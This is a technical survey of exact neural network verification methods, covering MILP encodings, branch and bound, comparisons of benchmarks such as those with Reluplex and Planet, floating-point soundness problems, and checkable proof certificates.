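A MILP solver starts by letting every b take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Maximising an output over this relaxation gives an upper bound on the true maximum. The bound before any branching is called the root bound. If some b comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with b = 0 and one with b = 1. It discards a branch if the branch's linear program has no solution or its bound is no better than a solution the solver already has.

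When b can be a fraction, constraints 4a and 4b allow h to rise to the smaller of c + (1 − b)M and bM. These are equal at b = (c + M)/(2M), which gives

h ≤ (c + M)/2.

In the running example, the true maximum of y = h₁ − 2h₂ is 0.5. In the relaxation, y is highest at x = 0.5 with h₂ = 0, so the root bound is (0.5 + M)/2. The smallest valid constant for the first node, M = 1, gives a bound of 0.75. M = 100 is also valid but gives 50.25.

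Branching on the first node removes this error for any M, because y is then at most 0 in one branch and 0.5 in the other, as in Planet's search. But the solver may have to branch where a tighter relaxation would have answered the query. To show that f cannot reach 0.8, a solver with M = 1 needs only the root bound, while one with M = 100 has to check both branches. In a network with hundreds of undecided nodes, the relaxation can greatly overestimate each node's output until the solver fixes that node's phase, so the solver finds contradictions late in the search.

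Very large constants also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept values of b that differ slightly from 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁵ and M is 10⁶, a node that counts as inactive can still output 10.

### Two bounds instead of one constant

Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a separate lower bound l and upper bound u on c. (This was the first version of the MIT group's paper, before Xiao joined as an author and the title changed.) If the bounds leave the phase open, the two constraints with b become

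h ≤ u·b and h ≤ c − l(1 − b).

The first requires b ≥ h/u, and the second requires b ≤ (c − l − h)/(−l). A suitable b exists only if

h ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper side of the triangle relaxation that Planet uses. A MILP solver with good bounds for each node therefore starts from Planet's relaxation without anyone having to add it.

A single M gives the same result as separate bounds only when −l = u, as for the first node of the running example. The second node's input lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so M must be at least 1.5. With M = 1.5 for that node, the relaxation allows y to fall to −1, compared with −0.5 under separate bounds and a true minimum of 0.

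The triangle uses only the range of c, but c is a weighted sum of earlier values, whose ranges can give further constraints. For example, if h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs in [0, 1], then at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. Adding h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, which always hold here, removes this error. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a general framework for constructing such tighter encodings.

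### Resilience over all inputs

Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure the robustness of a whole classifier instead of its robustness around a single image. For a class m, they consider every input for which the network makes m at least α times as probable as any other class. The maximum resilience Φ is the largest number such that no disturbance of these inputs smaller than Φ makes k or more other classes at least as probable as m. The size of a disturbance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input's components. The resilience of the network is the smallest Φ of any class.

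Their experiments used k = 2, so one other class may overtake m. The bound guarantees that m stays among the two most probable classes, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the network's answer doesn't change.

The probabilities come from softmax, which raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of the results. A MILP cannot express exponentials, but the definition only uses ratios of probabilities, in which the sum cancels out. Class m is at least α times as probable as class i exactly when its score is at least ln α higher. In an example from the paper, scores of 3 and 2 give probabilities of about 0.72 and 0.27, a ratio of e.

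Cheng and colleagues state that α = 25 restricts the analysis to inputs whose class has a probability above 0.95. This is correct for two classes, but with ten classes the guaranteed minimum is only 25/34, about 0.74, because the other nine can share the remaining probability.

The MILP contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the disturbed input. For each class other than m, an extra 0-1 variable marks whether its output is at least as large as m's on the disturbed input. At least k of these variables must be 1, and the solver minimises the total disturbance. Since the original input can lie anywhere in the domain, interval arithmetic fixes the phases of few ReLUs in advance.

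The method also covers arctangent nodes, but not exactly. For inputs between −1 and 1, it uses the approximation

arctan(c) ≈ (π/4)c + 0.273c(1 − |c|),

whose error is below 0.0038. At c = 0.5, for example, it gives 0.461 instead of 0.464. For other inputs, it introduces a variable for 1/c and uses the fact that arctan(c) and arctan(1/c) add up to π/2, or to −π/2 if c is negative. The products of variables turn the MILP into a harder, quadratic problem. Because the constraints allow for the approximation error, the computed resilience can be too low but not too high. The method is then sound but no longer complete.

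### Choosing M in practice

Cheng and colleagues first used interval arithmetic to find a suitable M for each node. They then tried a finer method that solves a small MILP for each node over the preceding layers, and set CPLEX to branch on nodes in early layers first. They tested the encodings on queries about single MNIST images, with a limit δ on the disturbance and a timeout of one hour. The table shows eight of the 20 queries, with times in seconds.

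| Hidden nodes | Digit | δ | Disturbance | M = 10,000 | M from intervals | Small MILPs and priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.075 | none exists | 478 | 187 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | none exists | timeout | timeout | 2,016 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.025 | none exists | 517 | 764 | 41 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | found | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.025 | none exists | timeout | timeout | 128 |
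| 200 | 1 | 0.05 | found | timeout | 261 | 3,198 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.025 | none exists | timeout | timeout | 54 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 | unknown | timeout | timeout | timeout |

CPLEX solved 12 of the 20 queries with M = 10,000, 13 with constants from interval arithmetic, and 18 with the small MILPs and branching priorities. Of the 12 queries it solved with both of the simpler encodings, it was faster with the interval constants on two and slower on seven. Interval arithmetic probably helped so little because, as Fischetti and Jo note, modern MILP solvers already pass the input limits through the network and work out reasonable constants themselves. The small MILPs provide information that this propagation misses, but solving them takes time, so some queries that had taken less than a second took minutes.

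Cheng and colleagues gave CPLEX a starting solution for computing Φ. They first found an input that the network confidently assigns to class m, then computed the smallest successful disturbance for that input alone. The size of that disturbance is an upper bound on Φ, so CPLEX could discard every branch that could not contain a smaller one. They also ran the search in parallel. On MNIST networks with 200 hidden nodes, using up to 32 threads shortened the time considerably, but increasing from 32 to 64 brought no further gain.

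They report exact resilience for smaller networks, with 15 or 70 hidden nodes. For one output of a 15-node game-playing network, Φ rose from 0.15 at α = 1.1 to 1.27 at α = 1.7, and each calculation took less than half a second. For 70-node networks that choose manoeuvres in a simulated traffic game, calculations on 360 parallel threads took between 86 seconds, at α = 78, and 2,247 seconds, at α = 2.3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes needs a high α to finish, which limits the guarantee to inputs the network classifies with great confidence.

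### Can the network produce a faulty output?

Lomuscio and Maganti took reachability from software verification. An output set is reachable from an input set if the network maps some point in the input set to a point in the output set. If linear constraints define both sets, reachability can be encoded as a MILP without an objective, and they prove that this MILP has a solution exactly when the output set is reachable. The proof assumes real arithmetic and a "sufficiently large" M.

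To allow for rounding, they let the equations between layers deviate slightly and had Gurobi minimise the total deviation, which could not exceed 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs). This reduces the risk that a rounding error hides a reachable output. A solution may be slightly inexact, but one can check it by running the network.

Their main example is a controller that keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It has three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. Gurobi proved three requirements, one of which concerned a single state and so needed only one run of the network. A fourth requirement was that the controller should clearly favor pushing right when the cart is near the left end of the track, for a range of speeds and pole angles. Gurobi took less than a second to find a state where this failed.

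| Network | Layer sizes | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | up to 0.04 |
| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | 0.48 to 47.28 |
| Reuters news articles | 1000, 512, 46 | 40.30 |
| MNIST, last layers only | 4608, 128, 10 | 8.54 |

(The text of the paper gives just over 2 seconds for MNIST, not 8.54.)

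Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that their encoding was much more efficient than the one Katz and colleagues had used with Gurobi, because it handled more than 500 ReLUs, whereas the Reluplex experiments went up to only 300. However, the 512 ReLUs of the Reuters network are in a single layer, and Lomuscio and Maganti had fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and knew in advance that a solution existed. The comparison with six-layer collision-avoidance networks therefore shows very little about which encoding is more efficient, and they noted themselves that a proper comparison would have to wait until Katz's group released its data.

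### Climbing first and proving afterwards

Dutta and colleagues wanted the full range of an output. A single MILP can compute it, but they expected this to take too long, so their tool Sherlock gives most of the optimisation to a faster method:

1. Sherlock picks an input and moves it uphill. Each move solves a linear program over the inputs that share the current phases.
2. When no move helps, Sherlock has reached some output u. It uses Gurobi to check whether any input gives at least u + δ, where δ is 0.001.
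3. If such an input exists, Sherlock climbs again from there. Otherwise it reports u + δ as the upper limit.

In the running example, a search that starts at x = −0.5 can't increase f, because f is flat there. Gurobi then looks for an input with f ≥ 0.001 and might return x = 0.3. From there, one linear program leads to x = 0.5, where f is 0.5. No input gives f ≥ 0.501, so Sherlock reports 0.501. The reported limit is never below the true maximum and never more than δ above it. The search must end, because each successful check raises the output by at least δ.

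Dutta and colleagues set M to a very large constant in place of infinity, and mentioned that one could estimate smaller values from the weights and the input limits.

On 1,400 random networks, with a limit of 20 minutes per network, Sherlock solved 953 and Reluplex solved 337, including 10 that Sherlock did not. Both did poorly on dense networks, and neither solved any of the 100 networks with five layers of 50 nodes and half of all connections present. Reluplex doesn't compute ranges, so the researchers used it in a binary search with a precision of 0.01.

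Many of Reluplex's failures were program errors rather than timeouts. In one group of very sparse networks, it solved only 3 of 100 but took less than two seconds on each, so errors probably stopped most of the other runs. The counts therefore reflect errors in a research prototype as well as the speed of its method.

A second test used six networks with two inputs, trained to imitate known functions. On a network with 100 hidden nodes, Sherlock took 1.9 seconds and Reluplex took 115. With 200 nodes, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex took 838. Reluplex exceeded the one-hour limit on the other four networks. Sherlock took just under ten minutes on the largest of these, which had 1,500 nodes.

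Sherlock also proved that changes to a block of 50 pixels in the corner of an MNIST image could not alter its class, because the score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4 and no other score exceeded 5.71. A class is possible only if the ranges allow it to have the highest score. Dutta and colleagues say the converse also holds, but it does not. If two scores are x and x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, their ranges overlap although the second score is always higher. Overlapping ranges therefore leave open whether the class can change.

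### Better bounds before the search

Fischetti and Jo presented their paper as a feasibility study. They point out that, unlike many problems with big-M constraints, these MILPs make it easy to find a feasible solution, because one can pick an input, run the network and read off the values of all the variables. This no longer works once a query restricts the outputs, because most inputs then produce outputs that violate the restriction.

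Their main contribution is a way to tighten the constants. They go through the network layer by layer and solve two MILPs for each node, one for the largest h and one for the largest s, using only the layers before it. Each result makes the next MILPs easier to solve. The bounds hold for every possible image, so they can be reused for all later queries on the same network.

They tested this on MNIST by looking for the smallest total change that turns a digit into a chosen wrong one (0 into 5, 1 into 6, and so on), whose score had to be at least 20% above all others. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. Proving that this change is optimal does not establish local robustness, because a smaller change might produce a different wrong digit or a smaller margin. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with runs that reached the 300-second limit counted as 300 seconds.

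| Hidden layers | Solved without tightening | Solved with tightening | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 | 12.1 |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 | 43.9 |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 | 171.1 |

These times exclude bound tightening, for which Fischetti and Jo allowed up to five minutes per bound. The largest of these networks has only 70 hidden nodes. Solving the MILP for a network with 186 hidden nodes in six layers took an hour or more.

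If the optimiser stops at a time limit, its bound is still usable. When it maximises a node's value, it keeps the best value found so far and a proven upper bound, which falls as the search continues but is valid at any time. Cheng and colleagues had written that such MILPs give correct bounds only when solved to the end, and the revised MIT paper corrects them. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) also uses known limits on the outputs to tighten the bounds, as Planet does.

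The MIT group calculated bounds for the neighbourhood of one image at a time. The work must be repeated for each image, but a small neighbourhood fixes many phases. In the revised paper, the group tries interval arithmetic first on each node and uses slower methods, such as linear programming, only if the phase is still open. A node with a fixed phase needs no 0-1 variable, so the number of undecided nodes matters more than the network's size. The table shows averages per MNIST image, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

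| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained to be provably robust | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional, trained to be provably robust | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 |
| One hidden layer, trained with another certified method | 500 | 298 | 312.4 |

For the first of these networks, the tightened bounds settled more than 95% of the images without branching. The group could therefore show that the network misclassified exactly 4.38% of the test images, counting those it would misclassify after some allowed change. All four networks had undergone some form of robust training, which tends to fix phases, so the times are weak evidence of how long ordinary networks of the same size would take.

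Running time also depended on the solver. The first network took 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.9 seconds with the open-source solver Cbc and 35.8 seconds with GLPK. Planet used GLPK, so these times support the suspicion that it narrowly lost to Gurobi more because of GLPK than because of its search method.

The group also switched off its improvements one at a time. With one symmetric constant in place of separate bounds, the average time rose to about 4,600 seconds. On this basis, the group expected its verifier to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three MILP verifiers that used a single constant. But it did not run those verifiers, and at least one of them, from Cheng's group, also used intervals to remove 0-1 variables.

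### The comparison with Reluplex

The MIT paper's claim of a large speedup over Reluplex changed between its two versions. In 2017, Tjeng and Tedrake computed the distance to the nearest adversarial example for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 nodes. Their slowest solve took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours). Guy Katz had told them that Reluplex took a median of two to three days on a network of the same size. They estimated the speedup at one to two orders of magnitude and attributed it to the MILP solver's ability to minimise the distance directly, whereas Reluplex has to test one distance after another.

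The revised paper reports a speedup of two to three orders of magnitude over Reluplex. Here too, the group took Reluplex's times from another paper instead of running it. The times came from a 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues, which covered small MNIST networks with 20 nodes per hidden layer. Different hardware could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of several hundred. The task again favoured a solver that can optimise, so the result doesn't show that MILP has the same advantage on a single yes-or-no query.

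The 2017 version also replaced independent pixel changes with blurring, and let the solver choose the blur's 5 × 5 grid of weights. Each blurred pixel is a linear function of these weights, so the problem remains a MILP. A blur could make the network classify an image as a chosen wrong digit in fewer than half of the combinations of image and wrong digit. For a small fraction of images, no blur changed the class.

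### Why Gurobi had timed out

These results seem to contradict the Reluplex paper, in which Gurobi solved three of eight queries and ran out of time whenever it had to split. None of the five MILP groups ran those queries, so one can only compare the conditions.

| Test | Constants | Inputs allowed | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi in the Reluplex paper | one very large M | five flight measurements | 300 in six layers |
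| Cheng and colleagues, single images | intervals or small MILPs | near one image | 100 to 200 |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | one large M | sets of states, or mostly fixed inputs | 48 to 512 |
| Dutta and colleagues | one very large M | a box of inputs | up to 1,500 |
| Revised MIT paper | separate bounds | near one image | up to 107,496, mostly decided |
| Fischetti and Jo | separate bounds from MILPs | all images | 24 to 70 |

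Branching itself was not the obstacle. In Fischetti and Jo's tests on the third network, CPLEX explored about 20,000 branches on average and still finished in 12 seconds. In the MIT group's tests on the network with 500 ReLUs, Gurobi explored about 4,600 branches per image.

The constant M alone can't explain the timeouts either. Dutta and colleagues also used a very large M, and Cheng's group gained little by replacing an M of 10,000 with constants from interval arithmetic. The clearest improvements came from bounds that required solving linear programs or MILPs, as in Planet's relaxation, Cheng's finer method, and Fischetti and Jo's tightening. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi no such bounds, while Reluplex tightened its own bounds throughout the search.

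The queries also differed. When the inputs are limited to those near a single image, most phases are fixed before the search begins. The eight collision-avoidance queries only tested whether an output could reach some value, apparently over wide ranges of all five inputs, which would leave most of the 300 ReLUs undecided. Fischetti and Jo's networks are the closest match, since they also have several layers and few restrictions on the input. Even with tight bounds, a third of the runs on their 70-node networks did not finish within five minutes. The four-hour timeouts in the Reluplex test, with 300 nodes and loose bounds, are consistent with that. The test therefore shows that a basic MILP encoding fails on deep networks with wide input regions, but not that MILP solvers are unsuitable for verification.

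As of 2025, MILP and SMT were still the standard exact encodings. Another common way to build a complete verifier is to combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Bound propagation passes limits through the network layer by layer, as interval arithmetic does. The resulting verifier splits cases as a MILP solver does, but it can compute its bounds without solving a linear program for each branch.

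## What the methods guaranteed and how they compared

All four approaches can end a search by reporting no violation, but that result rests on different conditions in each case.

| | DLV | Reluplex | Planet | MILP encodings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | grid points around one image's activation | values for all variables, with case splits where repairs keep failing | combinations of node phases | values of the 0-1 variables |
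| What prunes the search | division of nodes into features | bound tightening, undoing several splits at once | triangle relaxation, inferred phases, learned clauses | LP relaxation, bounds on each node |
| Layers | any activation function, in principle | linear, ReLU | linear, ReLU, MaxPool | linear, ReLU, MaxPool; arctangent approximately |
| Properties | one class throughout a region around one image | linear constraints on inputs and outputs | linear constraints on inputs and outputs | linear constraints, plus a linear quantity to optimise |
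| Arithmetic | runs of the network itself, with Z3 for supporting steps | floating point with a periodic error check | floating point with a fixed margin | the solver's floating point and tolerances |
| "No violation" is a proof if | the steps are minimal and the features independent | rounding has not changed the answer | rounding has not changed the answer | rounding has not changed the answer, and every M or node bound is valid |

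DLV's guarantee depends on how the network behaves between the tested points, which is usually intractable to check for large networks. The other three methods need only the program that does the calculation to meet certain conditions. These are much easier to meet, though none of the 2017 tools met them with certainty.

The MaxPool entry for MILP needs a short explanation, since the six inequalities in the previous section cover only ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues give each input cᵢ of a MaxPool node its own 0-1 variable bᵢ, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and add

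h ≥ cᵢ and h ≤ cᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − bᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower bound of cᵢ and u is an upper limit on all the inputs. The input with bᵢ = 1 must then equal the output h. For every other input, the right-hand side is at least u, so the constraint has no effect.

### Three solvers as one algorithm

Katz and Ehlers presented their tools as related to SMT solvers. Bunel and colleagues argue that both tools are forms of branch and bound, the method that MILP solvers use. To give all queries a common form, they turn each one into a minimisation problem by adding nodes to the end of the network until it has a single output g, which is positive wherever the property holds. The property is true if the minimum of g over the whole input region is positive.

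Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems, starting with only the original problem. For each subproblem, a relaxation gives a lower bound on g. If this bound is above 0, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the solver discards it. Running the network on any input in the subproblem gives an upper bound on the minimum of g. If g is 0 or less at that input, the input is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, the solver splits the subproblem and continues.

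In the running example, f stays below 0.6 if g = 0.6 − f is positive. Over [−1, 1], Planet's triangles limit f to 0.75, so the lower bound on g is −0.15, which neither proves nor refutes the property. One way to split the problem is to halve the input range. For x in [−1, 0], both ReLUs are inactive and g is 0.6. For x in [0, 1], the first ReLU is active and the second is still undecided, but its triangle is now small enough to limit f to 0.5, so g is at least 0.1. The solver discards both halves because g is positive on each, which proves the property.

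Neither Reluplex nor Planet splits the input range. Their choices fit the scheme as follows, alongside those of a MILP solver and BaBSB, the most successful variant Bunel's group built.

| | Reluplex | Planet | MILP solver | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it splits | by the phase of a ReLU that needed many repairs | by the phase of a node that the SAT solver picks | by the value of a 0-1 variable | by halving the range of one input |
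| Lower bound | a relaxation looser than the triangles | triangles built before the search | LP relaxation of the encoding | triangles rebuilt for every subproblem |
| Search for a counterexample | repairs of violated ReLUs | none until every phase is fixed | the solver's own heuristics | random inputs |
| Next subproblem | no priority | no priority | the solver's own rules | the one with the smallest lower bound |

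By their account, Reluplex's relaxation of an undecided ReLU consists of h ≥ 0, h ≥ c and h ≤ u. Its upper side is flat, whereas the upper side of the triangle slopes down towards the left corner. In the running example, the flat side allows h₁ = 1 at x = 0, so f could reach 1. This bound is no better than the one from interval arithmetic, and worse than the 0.75 that the triangles give.

BaBSB chooses which input to halve by trying each one with a fast bounding method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which estimates the answer to the triangle LP without solving it. These bounds are loose, but BaBSB uses them only to pick the split that looks most promising. It then solves the actual LPs for that split.

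### Where the scheme fits badly

Reluplex's repairs are the hardest part to classify. Bunel and colleagues treat them as a heuristic search for a counterexample, but they also influence which bounds Reluplex finds, because a repair can pivot the tableau and Reluplex derives its bounds from the tableau's equations. The number of repairs also determines which node Reluplex splits. The relaxation doesn't account for everything Reluplex can rule out, either. On its own, the relaxation allows f to reach 1, yet bound tightening refuted the 0.6 query without any splits.

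A worked example in the same paper simplifies Reluplex further. After one repair, the sum entering a ReLU is 4 although both network inputs are still 0, which violates the equation for that sum. In Reluplex as Katz and colleagues published it, the current values always satisfy the equations and can violate only bounds and ReLU constraints.

Planet's learned clauses pose a different difficulty. A clause such as "the first node is active" rules out phase combinations everywhere, including in parts of the search that Planet has not reached, whereas discarding a subproblem in branch and bound removes only that subproblem. SAT solvers also sometimes restart, abandoning their current choices, and Ehlers points out that the clauses preserve the reasons for earlier contradictions. A plain branch-and-bound search that threw away its list of subproblems would have to begin again. Bunel's group mentions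 conflict analysis as an extra source of pruning in both tools, but their general algorithm, which their own variants follow, doesn't include it.

They leave DLV out of the comparison because it gives no formal guarantee. DLV tests points, which give upper bounds on the minimum of g, but it has no lower bound for the space between them, so it can never justify discarding a region. The Lipschitz constant in the Oxford group's later work supplies such a bound.

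The unification therefore describes well what the three exact approaches have in common, but explains less fully why each is fast or slow. It was still useful because it showed which parts could be exchanged. For instance, Planet's relaxation works just as well with a different way of splitting.

### What the benchmarks measured

Bunel and colleagues ran the tools on three sets of queries, with two hours and 20 GB of memory per query on a single processor core:

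- 500 queries about Ehlers's vehicle-collision network
- 188 queries about the ACAS Xu networks
- 27 queries about new networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even

The researchers used the public versions of Reluplex and Planet. They found no public MILP verifier, so they wrote their own, MIPplanet, which combines the MIT group's encoding with node bounds from Planet's relaxation. A simpler baseline, BlackBox, passed the network to Gurobi without those bounds. When a tool reported a counterexample, the researchers ran the network on it and gave the tool no credit if the counterexample was invalid.

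Most tools solved all the vehicle-collision queries in about ten seconds each. Results differed more on the 188 ACAS Xu queries. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, solved 149 (79.26%) within two hours, while BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. BaBSB solved the same share as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time.

Reluplex's share is lower than one might expect from its own paper, in which it settled 166 of 171 network-property pairs. The two-hour time limit probably explains much of the gap. In the tests by Katz and colleagues, a proof of property 1 took 2.7 hours on average, so many would not have finished in time.

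The methods also differed greatly in how long they took per subproblem. The table gives the average on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries and the number of subproblems that would fit into two hours at that rate.

| Method | Splits on | LP solver | Seconds per subproblem | Subproblems in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | phases | GLPK | 0.0015 | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | phases | Gurobi | 0.017 | 424,000 |
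| Reluplex | phases | GLPK | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | phases | Gurobi | 1.69 | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | inputs | Gurobi | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| BaB | inputs | Gurobi | 2.11 | 3,400 |

BaBSB won even though it processes far fewer subproblems per hour than the existing tools. Its bounds take about a thousand times as long to compute as Planet's checks, but they rule out much more of the search space, so it needs far fewer subproblems to reach an answer.

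Two simpler variants, BaB and reluBaB, help explain this. BaB always halves the widest input range and needed about ten times as many subproblems as BaBSB, so the choice of which input to split matters a lot. ReluBaB splits phases instead of inputs and did nearly as well as BaB, so the choice between phases and inputs matters less. ReluBaB also did much better than Planet, although both use the same relaxation and split phases. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to reluBaB rebuilding the triangles for every subproblem. That is plausible, since narrower bounds shrink the triangles, but the two programs also differ in other ways. ReluBaB samples to find counterexamples and uses a faster LP solver, while only Planet learns clauses.

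Sampling noticeably helped on false properties. Planet found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks, whereas the new variants found them very quickly. Planet reports a counterexample only after it has fixed all 300 phases in one of these networks, while a random input can reveal a violation at the start.

The third set varied one feature of the network at a time, starting from 10 inputs and 4 layers of 25 hidden nodes. More inputs, wider layers and a smaller margin (a minimum of g closer to 0) all made the queries harder for every tool. No tool solved more than half of these queries. Because the trends were similar across tools, the researchers suspect that some queries are inherently hard, not just hard for a particular solver.

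They also compared four versions of their MILP verifier, and the results support the previous section's conclusion about bounds. On the ACAS Xu networks, the solver was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. Replacing the separate lower and upper bounds with one symmetric constant also slowed it down, but by less.

### How far to trust the ranking

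The comparison favoured the new variants in at least two respects, one of which was the solver. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the extended journal version, that Reluplex and Planet ran on GLPK while every other method used Gurobi, which may be faster. The effect could be large for Planet, which spends most of its time in GLPK.

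The ACAS Xu networks also have only five inputs. Halving five ranges a few times produces small boxes in which most phases are fixed, but an MNIST image has 784 inputs, and halving one pixel's range changes very little. The journal version acknowledges that splitting inputs often fails on large networks. For these it adds a variant, BaBSR, that splits phases and uses a single backward pass through the network to estimate which split would raise the lower bound most. It also stops using LPs to compute the node bounds, because each LP took more than two seconds on a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs. BaBSB's lead is therefore good evidence about networks with few inputs but little evidence about image classifiers.

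The study changed in other ways between versions. The conference paper describes an algorithm that splits the input region, whereas Reluplex and Planet split phases. The journal version allows either kind of split, which makes the claim of unification more accurate. In an earlier version of the conference paper, Bunel and colleagues listed error rates as well as success rates, and reported one wrong verdict from Reluplex that remained after Reluplex's developers had supplied tolerance settings. The final conference paper omits this verdict.

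### Exact methods, inexact arithmetic

A method with a completeness proof can still return a wrong verdict because the proof assumes exact real numbers, while the program rounds its results. With rounding, even the order of operations can change an answer. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

The definition of "complete" also varies. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as complete if it returns "true" for every true property, and sound if every property for which it returns "true" holds. By these definitions, a verifier can be complete but unsound, as a program that always answered "true" would be. Under the stricter definition used here, a complete verifier must also be sound.

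The 2017 tools had modest safeguards against numerical error. Reluplex checked for error every 5,000 pivots, but Katz and colleagues admitted that this did not guarantee soundness. Such a check detects drift in the current values, but it doesn't by itself re-examine cases already discarded because of a slightly wrong bound. Ehlers relied on a fixed margin of 0.0001 in Planet, and the MILP groups relied largely on the tolerances of Gurobi or CPLEX.

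Whether a rounding error matters depends on how close the true maximum of f is to the threshold in the query. The property that f stays below 0.5 is false, but only at x = 0.5. If rounding lowers the computed maximum to 0.4999999, the verifier discards the one case that contains the violation and reports a proof. For the 0.6 query, the same error is harmless because the true maximum is 0.1 below the threshold. Binary search for the largest safe distance routinely produces queries close to the threshold, since each step moves nearer to the border between robust and not robust. Ehlers generated his 500 vehicle-collision queries this way, which is why Bunel and colleagues used them to test accuracy.

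BlackBox and three of the four versions of the MILP verifier failed that test because they returned false counterexamples. These versions stopped at the first solution with g = 0, but because of the large constants in the encoding, the network's true output for that input was sometimes positive. The fourth version used Gurobi to minimise g and stopped only when g was negative, and it solved all 500 queries correctly.

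A false proof can do more damage than a false counterexample, because anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, while a proof has no such simple check. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that false proofs are a practical problem, because people can find or cause them deliberately. Given a pretrained network, the paper's method could efficiently search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims of robustness. The paper also showed that someone who designs the network can cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong results.

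None of this shows that the published proofs about the ACAS Xu networks are wrong. In the final version of their comparison, Bunel and colleagues observed no errors on those networks from any tool. This agreement is reassuring because the tools used different algorithms and two different LP solvers, but it covers only the queries that more than one tool could solve and doesn't provide the certainty that the word "exact" suggests. Reluplex, Planet and the MILP encodings are exact as mathematical methods, but rounding in their 2017 programs could change an answer.

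### Proofs that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers verifying the verifier itself close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is large and complex. The alternative is to have the verifier record its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Only the checker then has to be verified, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

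The certificate for a satisfiable query is simply the input that violates the property. For an unsatisfiable query, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a certificate that is a tree following the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of numbers, one for each linear constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding the results produces an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such numbers exist whenever the constraints have no solution, and an LP solver can produce them as it works.

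The 0.6 query needs a tree with one split, on the first ReLU:

- If the ReLU is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and y = −2h₂. Adding twice the constraint h₂ ≥ 0 gives y ≤ 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6.
- If it is active, then h₁ = x and y = x − 2h₂. Adding the constraints h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5, once each, gives 2h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. So y ≤ 0.5, which again contradicts y ≥ 0.6.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything, then multiplies and adds. It doesn't have to search or solve an LP, so it can use exact fractions. If rounding has corrupted the numbers, the contradiction doesn't appear and the checker rejects the certificate. This leaves the query open, which is much better than accepting a false proof.

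Bound tightening needs an extra kind of step because it uses the ReLU itself as well as linear constraints. *PICID* (2025) describes certificates that include lemmas for this purpose, each deriving one bound from another. For the 0.6 query, one lemma would derive c₁ ≥ 0.6 from h₁ ≥ 0.6. The certificate has to prove the starting bound with a separate list of numbers and name the rule that gives the new bound. Each lemma is valid only within the branch where the verifier derived it.

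The verifier Marabou produces certificates of this type for several piecewise linear activation functions. At first, their checker was part of Marabou. Researchers later wrote a separate checker in a language that let them both run it and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* considers this the first certified checker for neural network verification.

A certificate's size depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a complete proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. At about 37,000 splits each, Reluplex's proofs of property 1 would each need tens of thousands of separate contradictions. Much of the recent work therefore tries to shorten certificates.

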